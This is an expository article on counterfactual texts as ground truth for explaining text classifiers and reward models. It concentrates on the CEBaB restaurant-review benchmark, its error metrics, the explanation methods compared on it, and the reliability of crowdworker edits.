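# Human-written and model-generated counterfactuals as ground truth for explaining text classifiers

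## What does a counterfactual text measure?

A counterfactual text is an existing text as it would read if one of its properties were different and everything independent of that property stayed the same. Researchers in natural language processing use such texts to find out what drives the output of models that are hard to interpret. They run the model on both texts and take the difference between the outputs as the effect of the property. Nearly all the difficulty is in obtaining the counterfactual text.

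The "explained model", the one whose behaviour researchers want to explain, is here either a text classifier or a reward model. A text classifier gives a text a score for each of several classes. A classifier for restaurant reviews, for example, might give a probability to each rating from one star to five, which can be reduced to a single number by taking the most probable rating or the average rating. A reward model takes a prompt and a response, and returns one real number for the response's quality. Developers use reward models as stand-ins for human preferences when they train large language models, so if a reward model gives high scores to long or cheerful answers regardless of their content, training will push the language model toward such answers.

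These properties are concepts, or things about a text that people can name, such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review, the gender of the applicant in a CV, or the length of an answer. Work on reward models usually calls them attributes. Deleting a single word is often not enough to test a concept's effect, because a review can convey bad food over three sentences or only hint at it.

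### Why comparing averages fails

Comparing a model's average output on texts that have a concept with its average on texts that lack it requires no counterfactuals, but the result can be confounded, meaning that it includes the effects of other features that accompany the concept in the data. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for a reward model. Suppose we want to measure the effect of positive sentiment, but very negative responses in the data also tend to have more typos and sloppier formatting. The difference between the averages then combines the effects of sentiment, typos and formatting, so it can be large even if the reward model is completely insensitive to sentiment. Collecting more data won't help, because typos and sloppy formatting would still accompany negative sentiment.

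Images allow a cleaner demonstration because researchers can control everything in them. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one version of the data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. Flipping a bar's colour while keeping its position and width the same didn't change the prediction, so the true effect of colour was zero. But if the two orientations are equally common and the network is always right, it outputs "vertical" for 90% of green bars and 10% of red ones, so comparing these averages would suggest a huge effect of colour. TCAV, a published explanation method that looks for directions in a network's internal representation that correspond to concepts,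 also wrongly gave colour an importance of 1.0 on this dataset, though it correctly gave zero on a version where colour and orientation were unrelated.

### Individual and average effects

What gave the right answer for the bars was a pair of inputs that differed in colour and in nothing else. The definitions for text follow the same idea. Write f for the explained model, x for the original text and x′ for its counterfactual. Then

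individual effect = f(x′) − f(x)

and the average effect is the mean of the individual effects over a set of texts. If f returns a vector of class probabilities, the individual effect is a vector too, with one entry for the change in each class. The literature calls the individual effect the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) and the average one the causal concept effect (CaCE), or, for reward models, the average treatment effect (ATE).

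The differences being averaged must all run in the same direction, say from negative to positive, so the sign must be flipped when the original text is the positive one. The average also depends on which texts are included. Reber and colleagues separated the average over responses that already have the attribute from the average over responses that lack it, and found that the two can differ substantially. For example, making a helpful answer unhelpful may lower the reward by less than making an unhelpful answer helpful raises it.

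The average effect can also be small when the individual effects are large. For example, if a change raises the output by one star on half the reviews and lowers it by one star on the other half, the average effect is zero.

### An example with a lobster

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) is a benchmark of restaurant reviews that crowdworkers edited one aspect at a time. The paper illustrates this design with a toy review and several edits of it. The overall ratings run from 1 to 5.

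| Version of the review | Human rating | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." | 4 | (original) |
| The lobster is terrible | 2 | −2 |
| The lobster goes unmentioned | 3 | −1 |
| The waiter is friendly | 5 | +1 |
| The music is excellent too | 4 | 0 |

Changing the lobster from excellent to terrible lowers people's rating of the review from 4 to 2, an effect of −2. Suppose a classifier gives the original 3.9 stars and the terrible-lobster version 2.3 (these numbers are invented). The effect of food on the classifier's rating is then 2.3 − 3.9 = −1.6.

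An explanation of this classifier should report −1.6. A value of −2 would describe the human raters instead of the model. It would also hide the gap of 0.4, which an explanation should reveal because it shows that this classifier gives food less weight than human raters do. In this literature, faithfulness always means faithfulness to the explained model, including its errors.

In real data, too, the same edit can affect human ratings and classifier predictions differently. In CEBaB, changing food from negative to positive raised the human rating by an average of 1.84 stars and the prediction of a classifier built on the language model BERT by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42, so the prediction changed about 45% more than the human rating. Abraham and colleagues call the two sets of effects well aligned, which is fair for food but less so for service.

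### Where the second text comes from

When a diner reviews an evening at a restaurant, nobody observes the review the same diner would have written after the same evening with worse lobster. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In a drug trial, the missing item is an outcome, namely how the treated patient would have fared without the drug. With a text classifier, the missing item is the text itself, since anyone with access to the model can run it on any text they have.

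*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) points out that a true counterfactual requires knowledge of the complete process that generated the original text, which nobody has for a real review. There is also no single "review the diner would have written", because the same evening could have led to many different wordings. The formal definition of the individual effect averages the model's output over all of these wordings, but in practice researchers usually use only one.

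The substitute text can come from four sources. In a human edit, a person changes the original text to meet a stated goal, such as describing the food as bad. In a model rewrite, a language model is instructed to change one concept and leave the rest alone. In matching, researchers search existing texts for one, usually by a different author, that has the desired concept value and otherwise resembles the original. A structural counterfactual is available only when researchers generated the original text from a fully specified causal model. They can then change one variable, keep all the background variables the same, and generate the text again.

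The same subtraction is used for texts from all four sources, but the results may well differ, even for one review and one classifier. A benchmark uses texts from one source to compute "reference effects", then scores explanation methods by how close their estimates come to those effects. Some of these methods also use model rewrites or matched texts to compute their estimates. If the benchmark and a method get their texts the same way, they may agree for that reason alone.

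### Counterfactual explanations are something else

The word "counterfactual" has a second use in machine learning that is easily confused with the first. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that flips the model's prediction. In *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) pose this as the optimisation problem of finding the text c closest to the original x for which f(c) equals some desired class y′. The idea started with tabular data (how much would this applicant have had to earn to get the loan?), and there is now a large literature on applying it to text.

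Effect estimation measures how a classifier's output responds to a chosen change in the text, while counterfactual explanation searches for a change that produces a chosen output. An effect of zero is a valid result for effect estimation but a failed search for counterfactual explanation. A counterfactual explanation is also specific to one classifier, because the search depends on where that classifier's prediction flips. In contrast, a review edited to criticize the food can be used to measure the effect of food on any classifier's output.

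The lobster review shows that a very small edit can change more than one concept. Replacing "Excellent" with "Mediocre" may well lower a classifier's prediction from 4 stars to 3, but the word describes both the lobster and the decor, so we can't use this edit to measure the effect of either one. To change only the food, an editor has to restructure the sentence and give the decor its own adjective. Human editors have produced both kinds of text, but a dataset of "human counterfactuals" does not measure concept effects if its editors were asked to flip the label.

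### What may change along with the concept

The definition at the start left some room: everything *independent* of the concept stays the same. What about things that depend on it?

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that generates its texts from known causal models, includes a dataset of CV-style personal statements. In the dataset's causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, age influences both education and work experience, and education influences work experience. If a counterfactual changes an applicant's education from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate, age has to stay the same, because it is a confounder of education's effect and education doesn't affect it. Work experience is a mediator, meaning that it lies on a path from education to the text, so a counterfactual can defensibly either hold it fixed or let it change with education.

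A counterfactual CV that gives an applicant a doctorate can treat their years in work in two ways. If it keeps the number of years the same, the difference in the classifier's output is the direct effect of education. If it changes the number to what it would have been had this applicant earned a doctorate, the difference is the total effect. The distinction also applies beyond text. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), which deals with generated images, follows a 2001 definition by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and keeps mediators, the role years in work plays here, at their observed values when it computes a direct effect.

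Suppose a screening classifier scores the original CV at 0.50, a version with only the degree changed at 0.58, and a version with the degree changed and more work experience at 0.66. The direct effect of the degree is 0.08 and the total effect is 0.16. The total effect also depends on how one assumes education affects experience. In LIBERTy's graph, more education tends to bring more work experience, but one could just as reasonably assume that time in graduate school reduces work experience, in which case the total effect might be smaller than the direct one.

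Whether to report the direct or the total effect depends on the question, and the choice can matter a great deal. In the same graph, gender influences a candidate's quality only through education and what follows from it, so a classifier that had learned this structure perfectly would show no direct effect of gender. An auditor who changed only the gender in each CV would find no effect, even though the total effect could be substantial.

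Published work differs on whether a counterfactual text should measure a direct or a total effect, and the choice is not always explicit. Goyal and colleagues measure a direct effect by setting one concept and leaving all the others as they were, though they note that this may be impossible when concepts exclude one another. Reber and colleagues also aim for a direct effect, since they want pairs of responses that are identical except for the attribute. Toker and colleagues let a change in one concept carry through to its consequences, so their reference effects are total. Gat and colleagues allow for either, because their rewriting instructions name the concepts to hold fixed, and adding the mediators to that list turns a total effect into a direct one. The choice hardly arises in CEBaB, whose causal graph has no hierarchy among food, service, ambiance and noise. But in the CV data, a careful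 minimal edit and a structural counterfactual can give different effects even when both are correct.

Rewrite instructions for reward models have the same ambiguity. One instruction that Reber and colleagues consider is to write a more helpful response that provides "additional relevant information or clarification". A response with more information will nearly always be longer. If the aim is to estimate a direct effect, the extra length is contamination that must be removed. If the aim is to estimate a total effect, the length is part of the effect of being more helpful, and removing it would bias the estimate.

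## How does the CEBaB benchmark use human edits as ground truth?

To build CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to make thousands of edits to restaurant reviews. Each edit was meant to change what a review says about one of four aspects of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) and leave the rest alone. An explanation method has to predict how an edit changes a classifier's output without access to the edited review.

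### Building the dataset

CEBaB started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants, taken from the booking site OpenTable. In each editing task, a worker changed one review to make one aspect positive, make it negative, or hide the diner's opinion of it so that its value became "unknown". The 183 workers in this phase earned $0.25 per edit. They wrote between five and six edits per review on average, which brought the total to 15,089 texts.

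Some edits changed a single phrase. One worker took the review "The food was average, but the service was terrible" and changed the food to "above average", and the majority rating rose from 2 stars to 3. Many other edits replaced or deleted most of the review. Abraham and colleagues divided the number of character changes in each edit by the length of the longer text, and the distribution has one peak around 0.28 and another around 0.77.

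Workers then labelled the texts in two further phases. Five people marked each aspect as positive, negative or "can't tell", and five people gave the whole text a rating from 1 to 5 stars. A majority label is one that at least three of the five chose. For 99% of the edits, the majority label for the target aspect matches the edit's goal. This rate is high, but it covers only the target aspect, and an edit can reach its goal while also changing other things. Workers disagreed more about the star ratings, and 12% of the texts have no majority rating.

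The reference effects come from edit pairs. An edit pair is two texts that share an original and whose labels differ in exactly one aspect. One of the two can be the original itself. In the lobster example, the version with terrible lobster and the version with no lobster form a pair for the change from negative to unknown food. Because the other labels have to match, an edit that visibly changed a second aspect doesn't form a pair with its original, but this rule doesn't exclude edits that also changed something outside the four aspects. CEBaB has 9,768 edit pairs, from 3,505 for food down to 1,613 for noise. Only 208 pairs have negative noise in one text and unknown noise in the other.

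### Keeping the answers out of the training data

Abraham and colleagues put each original review and all its edits into the same split of the data, so that no model would be tested on a review after training on another version of it. If the original or any of its edits lacked a majority label, the whole group went into the training set. The 3,361 development and test texts therefore all have majority labels, and they are probably somewhat clearer than restaurant reviews in general.

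The training set comes in two versions. The "inclusive" version contains all 11,728 training texts, while the "exclusive" version contains only 1,755, one from each family. The exclusive version prevents a classifier from training on both the 4-star lobster review and its 2-star terrible-lobster version. Only the food differs between these two texts, so their ratings come close to showing the effect of food directly. Ordinary review data never contain such pairs, so a classifier that had learned from them would be an unusual one to explain. An explanation method with access to the pairs could also use them to look up the effects it was supposed to estimate. Abraham and colleagues therefore trained the classifiers in their experiments on the exclusive version, and none of the explanation methods they tested used the edited training pairs.

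### How people and BERT react to the same changes

Since every text has human ratings, CEBaB also shows how much each change to a text affects people's ratings. The table compares the average change in people's star ratings with the average change in a BERT classifier's predictions, where each prediction is the rating with the highest probability.

| Aspect | Negative to positive: people | BERT | Negative to unknown: people | BERT | Positive to unknown: people | BERT |
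|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.00 | −1.02 | −0.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.79 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real-world effects. For all three kinds of change, food has the largest effect and noise the smallest, on both people's ratings and BERT's. But when an opinion changes from negative to positive, BERT's ratings rise 37% more than people's for ambiance and slightly more than that for service, while for food and noise the two increases differ by less than 5%. When an edit removes an opinion, BERT's ratings never change more than people's and often change less. For example, removing a complaint about the food raises people's ratings by 1.37 stars and BERT's by only 1.00.

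These gaps may not be entirely due to BERT. For any single review, the effect of changing negative to positive must equal the sum of the effects of changing negative to unknown and unknown to positive. BERT's averages roughly fit this rule (for service, 0.89 + 0.45 = 1.34, close to 1.42), but the human averages don't (0.91 + 0.53 = 1.44, far from 0.98). The human averages for different changes must therefore come from different sets of reviews, and the choice of reviews alone can apparently shift an average by almost half a star. That is as large as the whole gap between BERT's 1.42 and the human 0.98 for service. The human figures combine the training, development and test sets, so if the BERT figures come from test reviews only, the difference in reviews may explain part of the gap.

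None of this affects the scoring of explanation methods, because the reference effects use only the classifier's outputs.

### Scoring an explanation

Write f for the classifier, x and x′ for the two texts of an edit pair, and E(x, c′) for an explanation method's estimate of what happens to the output if the concept in x takes the new value c′. The error distance, which Abraham and colleagues call the ICaCE-Error, is the average over all edit pairs in a set D:

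error distance = (1/|D|) Σ Dist( f(x′) − f(x), E(x, c′) )

With five possible star ratings, both the reference effect r = f(x′) − f(x) and the estimate e = E(x, c′) are lists of five numbers, one for the change in each rating's probability. Abraham and colleagues compare them with three distances:

- Cosine distance, 1 − (r·e)/(‖r‖‖e‖), measures whether the two effects point in the same direction and ignores their size.
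- Norm difference, |‖r‖ − ‖e‖|, measures whether they have the same size and ignores their direction.
- L2 distance, ‖r − e‖, is the ordinary Euclidean distance and depends on both.

These behave differently. For example, suppose an edit moves 0.6 of a classifier's probability from 4 stars to 2 stars, and we use several explanations to predict this shift.

| Estimated effect | Cosine | Norm difference | L2 |
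|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 moves from 4 stars to 2 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 moves from 4 stars to 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 moves from 4 stars to 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 moves from 2 stars to 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.70 |
| Nothing moves | undefined | 0.85 | 0.85 |

An explanation that gets the effect exactly backwards has a perfect norm difference, so that distance means little by itself. The example also shows a weakness of all three distances: they treat the star ratings as unordered categories. An estimate that the review would drop to 3 stars is wrong but sensible, while an estimate that it would rise to 5 stars is absurd, yet both get the same scores. By L2, both are also no better than an estimate of no effect.

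### The methods

Abraham and colleagues tested six published explanation methods, adapting several of them so that they would produce an estimate for each individual review.

- CONEXP takes the classifier's average output on reviews with the new concept value and subtracts its average output on reviews with the old one. This is the comparison of averages that gave the wrong answer for the coloured bars. Its estimate is the same for every review.
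- S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels alone. The estimate is the change in the regression's prediction when one label changes.
- TCAV finds a direction in the classifier's internal representation that separates reviews mentioning an aspect from reviews that don't, and measures how fast the output changes along it.
- ConceptSHAP uses similar directions, together with Shapley values from game theory. It averages how much the output changes when the concept joins each possible subset of the other concepts.
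- CausaLM trains a second language model whose representation lacks the concept but keeps the other concept most correlated with it. The estimate is the difference between the outputs of classifiers built on the two models.
- INLP trains a linear classifier to detect the concept in the representation, deletes the information it relied on, and repeats this ten times. The estimate is the difference between the outputs before and after the deletions.

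CausaLM and INLP can only estimate the effect of removing an opinion, because they delete a concept rather than change its value.

As a baseline, Abraham and colleagues used a simple form of matching called approximate counterfactuals, or "Approx". Suppose we want the effect of bad food on the lobster review, which praises the decor and criticizes the waiter. The baseline picks a random original review that criticizes the food and service, praises the ambiance and doesn't mention noise. It then subtracts the classifier's output on the lobster review from its output on the sampled one. A separate model predicts the aspect labels, so the baseline needs no human labels for the review it explains. It also doesn't need access to the inside of the classifier.

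### The results

These are the error distances for the five-star BERT classifier, where lower is better. The random explainer takes the difference between two random sets of probabilities.

| Method | Uses the direction of the change | Uses labels for all four aspects | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | yes | yes | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | yes | yes | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
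| CONEXP | yes | no | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| INLP | no | no | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | no | no | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | no | no | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | no | no | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Random | no | no | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues concluded that the baseline did best overall, with INLP matching it on cosine distance, and that the field needs better explanation methods. The baseline clearly led on norm difference, but S-Learner did better on L2, the only distance that accounts for both direction and size. S-Learner also had the better L2 results for the other three five-star classifiers they tested, which were built on RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of neural network. The baseline's best results came with classifiers that only distinguish positive from negative reviews. For the BERT version, its L2 error was 0.19, against 0.31 for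 S-Learner.

The methods' different rankings on L2 and norm difference probably come from how they handle the peculiarities of individual reviews. The baseline samples a review that has the right aspect labels, but another diner wrote it about another restaurant, perhaps in much stronger language, and these differences affect the estimate. S-Learner's regression averages over many reviews, which reduces the effect of such differences and lowers the L2 error. The averaging also tends to make its estimates too small, whereas the baseline's estimates usually have a realistic size because each is the difference between two actual outputs.

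Random guessing is easy to beat on L2, so an explanation that always reports no effect would be a better comparison. Abraham and colleagues didn't include one, but CausaLM did nearly the same thing for the five-star LSTM classifier. Its cosine distance was 1.00, and its error was 0.76 on both L2 and norm difference. This combination is only possible if its estimates were close to zero, so always reporting no effect would also score about 0.76. S-Learner did slightly better, at 0.73, but the baseline, which samples a similar review, did worse, at 0.86.

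All these scores are for individual effects. Abraham and colleagues also defined errors for average effects but didn't use them to evaluate the methods, because they think the most practical question is why a model gave a particular output for an actual input. The methods could rank quite differently on average effects. If the quirks of the sampled reviews are random, they will largely cancel out over hundreds of pairs, so the baseline's average could be accurate even though its individual estimates are noisy.

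### Why access to labels and direction matters

CONEXP, S-Learner and the baseline use both the old and the new value of the concept. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, CausaLM and INLP use only the review and the name of the concept, so they give the same estimate whether the food becomes good or bad.

This is a serious problem for reviews that don't mention the food. Adding praise and adding criticism should push the classifier's output in roughly opposite directions, and a single estimate can't match both. If the two reference effects point in exactly opposite directions, the cosine distances from any estimate to them average 1, the same as for random guessing. This may partly explain why TCAV scored 1.00 for BERT. Also, the direction TCAV used separates reviews that mention the food from those that don't, so praise and criticism lie on the same side.

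Labels for all four aspects also help separate one aspect's effect from another's. Restaurants with bad food may well have bad service too, in which case CONEXP's difference between averages for food includes some of the effect of service. The baseline avoids this by holding the other three labels fixed, and S-Learner by including them in its regression. CEBaB is also a favourable setting for both approaches, because the four aspects cover most of what the classifiers use. When Abraham and colleagues kept only the four concept directions of a classifier's representation, the classifier retained more than 90% of its accuracy above chance. Matching on labels would work less well for texts whose important concepts nobody has labelled.

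INLP gets a good cosine score even though it has neither kind of information. Removing praise for the food lowers the predicted rating, and so does replacing the praise with criticism, so an estimate of the effect of removal has roughly the right direction in both cases. Abraham and colleagues suggest that INLP also benefits from working directly on the original classifier, as the baseline does, while CausaLM trains a new model. Results for the other classifiers make this explanation doubtful, since INLP's cosine distance was 0.58 for RoBERTa but 1.00 for GPT-2, no better than chance.

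So the ranking reflects the information available to each method as well as the quality of its approach. It is good evidence that someone who has concept labels should use them, but much weaker evidence that, for example, TCAV's approach is worse than S-Learner's.

### Later work with the same edits

Later researchers have used the human edits as the gold standard for evaluating new methods. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) modified INLP to account for the direction of a concept change. Instead of only deleting the part of the representation that encodes a concept, they replaced it with the corresponding part from texts that have the new value. For the five-star BERT classifier, this reduced the cosine distance from 0.60 to 0.54, lower than any score in the original comparison, and the norm difference from 0.72 to 0.61. On GPT-2, the cosine distance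 only fell from 1.00 to 0.99. Guerner and colleagues report that their approach occasionally beats the other methods on CEBaB, but the best earlier scores they list omit the sampled-review baseline. For norm difference on BERT, they list 0.54 as the best earlier score, although the baseline had reached 0.44.

Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, also edited the representation instead of the text, using a regression to predict the concept's part of the representation under the new value. Their method had lower errors than the baseline on L2 (0.71 against 0.81) and norm difference (0.41 against 0.49), but a slightly higher error on cosine distance (0.87 against 0.83). Their estimates of average effects were less accurate. Changing service from negative to positive raised their classifier's rating by 1.36 stars according to the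 human edits, while their method estimated 2.02. This overestimate of almost 50% is hard to reconcile with their description of the two sets of averages as well aligned.

Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, used the edits to study what happens when some concepts have no labels. They hid one or two of the four aspects and added artificial concepts built from information in the classifier's representation that the visible labels didn't capture. With two aspects hidden, S-Learner's L2 error for BERT was 1.29 and MCCE's was 1.02. MCCE's error was about the same as that of Causal Proxy Models, which, unlike MCCE, need edited pairs for training. Scores from different papers are not comparable, even when the metric has the same name. Gao and Chen report an L2 error of 1.52 for the sampled-review baseline on BERT, nearly twice the originally reported 0.81.

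More recent work has often used CEBaB for other purposes. *V-CEM* (2025) uses the four aspects as concept labels to train models that first predict concepts and then use them to predict the final answer. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) also treats the aspects as concepts and infers a review's overall rating from them. Such tasks need labelled reviews but no edit pairs. CEBaB's scoring scheme has also been used beyond restaurant reviews. For LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues kept the error distance and added order-faithfulness, which measures how often a method ranks two concept changes in the same order as the reference effects do.

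In 2024, Gao and Chen knew of no other public dataset with the labelled counterfactuals needed to assess concept effects, and they listed their reliance on a single dataset as a limitation. The other comparisons here share this limitation, so any systematic error in the crowdworkers' edits would affect the reference effects used in all of them.

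## How reliable are human edits?

Collecting many human edits cancels out errors that vary from one edit to the next, but not errors that come from habits most editors share.

### Edits that flip a label

Crowdsourced counterfactual editing is older than CEBaB. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used it in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* to try to stop classifiers from relying on accidental features of their training data. For example, a classifier trained on movie reviews may learn that the word "horror" signals a negative review. If an editor turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one, the word "horror" stays in the text, and a classifier trained on both versions can no longer use it to predict the label. Training data extended with such edits is called counterfactually augmented data.

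Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk produced 2,440 revised movie reviews. They had to make the opposite label apply to each review, keep the text coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes and paid $0.65. Other workers produced 9,064 revised sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither.

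In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) used similar edits to test models rather than to train them. A contrast set is a test example together with a few slightly changed versions, most of which have a different correct label. The editors were researchers who knew the dataset well and in most cases had created it. They wrote 5,856 changed examples for ten datasets, usually spending one to three minutes on each. Gardner and colleagues advised against using crowdworkers because it is hard to explain to non-experts which phenomena a dataset is meant to cover.

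One of the ten datasets allows a comparison between experts and crowdworkers, because the experts edited the same 488 test reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had used. Gardner and colleagues' BERT classifier labelled 84.2% of the expert edits correctly, while the one Kaushik and colleagues trained on 19,000 original reviews labelled 88.3% of the crowdworkers' edits correctly. Gardner and colleagues don't give the size of their training set, but the two classifiers are probably comparable, since they did about equally well on the original reviews (93.8% and 93.2%). The gap on the edits is about 20 reviews out of 488, and chance could explain part of it. Mislabelled expert edits probably don't explain it, because people labelled 94.3% of a sample of the original reviews correctly and 93.9% of the expert edits. How hard an edited review is for a classifier seems to depend partly on who edited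 it, even when the original review and the target label are the same.

Although these editors had to flip a label instead of changing a single concept, their texts are good evidence of what people do when asked to change one thing in a text and leave the rest alone.

### Where editors differ and where they agree

Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers and compared the places where each worker had replaced or inserted words. Both workers had changed only 25.5% of the places that at least one of them had changed. The overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks, and 16.2% for the longest reviews.

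Human edits may be less diverse than this suggests, because two editors can work on different sentences and still make the same kind of change. When workers made a negative review positive, the words they inserted most often included "great", "good", "best" and "amazing". Such blunt wording may explain why opinions in edited reviews seem to have been easier to recognize from individual words. A simple classifier that only uses word frequencies got 80.0% of original reviews right after training on 1,707 originals, while the same type of classifier got 91.2% of edited reviews right after training on 1,707 edited ones. Edited texts may therefore show how a classifier reacts to plainly stated opinions, which isn't necessarily how it reacts to the hints and qualifications in real reviews.

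Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether a model can distinguish edited texts from originals. BERT did so with 77.3% accuracy for movie reviews, where guessing would give 50%. It may have relied on the editors' style or on leftovers from the original, such as negative words in a review edited to be positive. In either case, the edits changed more than the sentiment or left the text less natural than before. For the inference data, BERT did little better than always choosing the more common class.

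Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied how narrow the edits are and how this affects models trained on them. Of the edits they classified by type in the inference data, 2,760 replaced a short phrase, 1,568 replaced a few single words, and 1,462 only inserted text. Only 344 changed a quantity and 200 a negation.

In one of Joshi and He's examples, the premise describes two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor makes the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking". All the other words appear once with each label, so a classifier that learns from this pair alone will ignore them. It will then fail if someone makes the hypothesis false by changing "two" to "three", although the number is just as relevant as the verb. Joshi and He also proved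 a version of this for a linear model. If editors change only some of the features that determine the label, the model treats the unchanged ones as irrelevant and can perform worse than a model trained without edits.

They then tested this on real edits by training RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edits of a single type. The table compares its accuracy with that of a model trained on 1,400 unedited examples.

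| Training data | Accuracy on insertions | On word replacements | On negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Insertions | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 76.4% | 77.1% | 66.8% |

The model trained on insertions got better at insertions and worse at the other types. Training on phrase replacements did less harm, probably because that category covers many kinds of change. Mixing more types of edits, with the total number held constant, improved accuracy on a different inference dataset. But adding more edits of the usual mix soon stopped helping, and beyond about 2,000 examples the unedited data gave better results. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise reports no advantage over a similar amount of unedited data, though it still supports using such edits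 for testing.

The edits even strengthened a bias they were supposed to remove. In the original inference data, hypotheses with a negation such as "not" are contradictions disproportionately often, so models learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. Editors who needed a contradiction apparently also used "not", and the association was stronger in the edited data. On examples that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, models trained on the edits were 55.7% accurate, compared with 63.3% for models trained on unedited examples.

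CEBaB's classifiers and the explanation methods in its original comparison weren't trained on edited pairs, so this damage doesn't carry over to them. CEBaB's edits may be similarly narrow, though. If most editors express bad food with a handful of phrases such as "terrible food", the reference effects describe the classifier's response to those phrases. An explanation method could then score well but be quite wrong about a review that only hints that the fish wasn't fresh.

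### What CEBaB's validators didn't check

CEBaB's validators didn't judge whether an edit had changed the review's length, style or any content beyond the four aspects. Many of the edits replaced or deleted most of the review. Removing the food from a review that is mostly about food also changes its length and level of detail. In one pair, an editor cut "I liked the restaurant a lot and loved the meal. Found the chicken great!" to "I liked the restaurant a lot". A classifier that responds to length or detail will respond to this edit for reasons unrelated to food.

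This pair comes from a random sample of eight edit pairs that Abraham and colleagues published. Two of the eight have serious flaws. The first consists of these texts, both of which are edits of a third one:

- "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" (1 star)
- "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" (5 stars)

The diner's opinion of the whole visit changed, but CEBaB records a change from negative to unknown ambiance. Three of five validators thought "hated our afternoon" was negative about the ambiance, and three of five couldn't tell what "loved our afternoon" implied about it. If one of the three who chose "negative" had chosen "can't tell", the two texts would have had the same ambiance label and wouldn't have formed a pair.

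People's ratings rise by 0.91 stars on average when an edit removes a complaint about the ambiance, but here they rose by four. Suppose a classifier's rating also rises from 1 star to 5. An explanation method that predicts a rise of 0.79 stars, BERT's average effect for this kind of change, will be off by 3.21 stars. The evaluation would penalize the method for not attributing the diner's change of opinion to the ambiance.

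The other flawed pair changes noise from unknown to negative:

- "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant." (3 stars, original)
- "At the heart of it, this is an extremely loud restaurant." (1 star)

The editor added a complaint about noise but deleted the mention of the hotel. The capital letters suggest that the hotel was the diner's main complaint, so the two-star drop combines the effects of adding one criticism and removing another. A more careful edit would have been "this is a HOTEL restaurant, and an extremely loud one". The pair still meets CEBaB's matching rule because being in a hotel isn't one of the four aspects.

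Two more pairs contain smaller off-target changes. In one, a review of a jazz brunch describes the ambiance as "quiet" in the version with good service and "quite" in the version with bad service, so the versions also differ by a spelling mistake. In the other, the edit that removes information about the food also removes the words "very unreasonable", which were probably about the price.

The sample is too small to show how common such flaws are. Two of the eight pairs had serious flaws, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. But both of those pairs counted as successes on the target aspect, so the 99% success rate is weak evidence that an edit changed only that aspect. Human editors also have no special advantage in making the intended change. In the human evaluation for *DISCO* (2022), counterfactuals written by a language model flipped the intended label more often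 than human-written ones.

The sample also shows how much changes within one category can vary in strength. "The food was average" counts as negative, by three votes out of five, so changing it to "above average" is a change from negative to positive food. Changing a "flavorless and rubbery" pasta dish to one that is "cooked great" falls in the same category. A method that uses only the labels has to give both changes the same estimate if the other three labels also match, and at least one of the estimates will probably be wrong. This is a limitation of three-valued labels more than a mistake by the editors, but it affects the error distance in the same way.

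### Two edits with the same goal

The most direct way to measure editing noise is to have the same edit made twice. CEBaB contains 176 such pairs, each made up of two different texts edited from the same review with the same goal. Abraham and colleagues compared the human ratings of the two versions. In 132 pairs, both versions have a majority rating, and in most of these pairs the two ratings differ by at most one star. The differences are smaller when each text's five ratings are averaged. They conclude that editing is somewhat noisy but that the noise has no major effect on the final rating.

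But one star is larger than nine of the twelve average effects that CEBaB reports for people's ratings. Removing a complaint about noise, for example, changes a review's rating by 0.48 stars on average. If two editors each remove that complaint from the same review and the ratings of their versions differ by one star, that difference is about twice the average effect.

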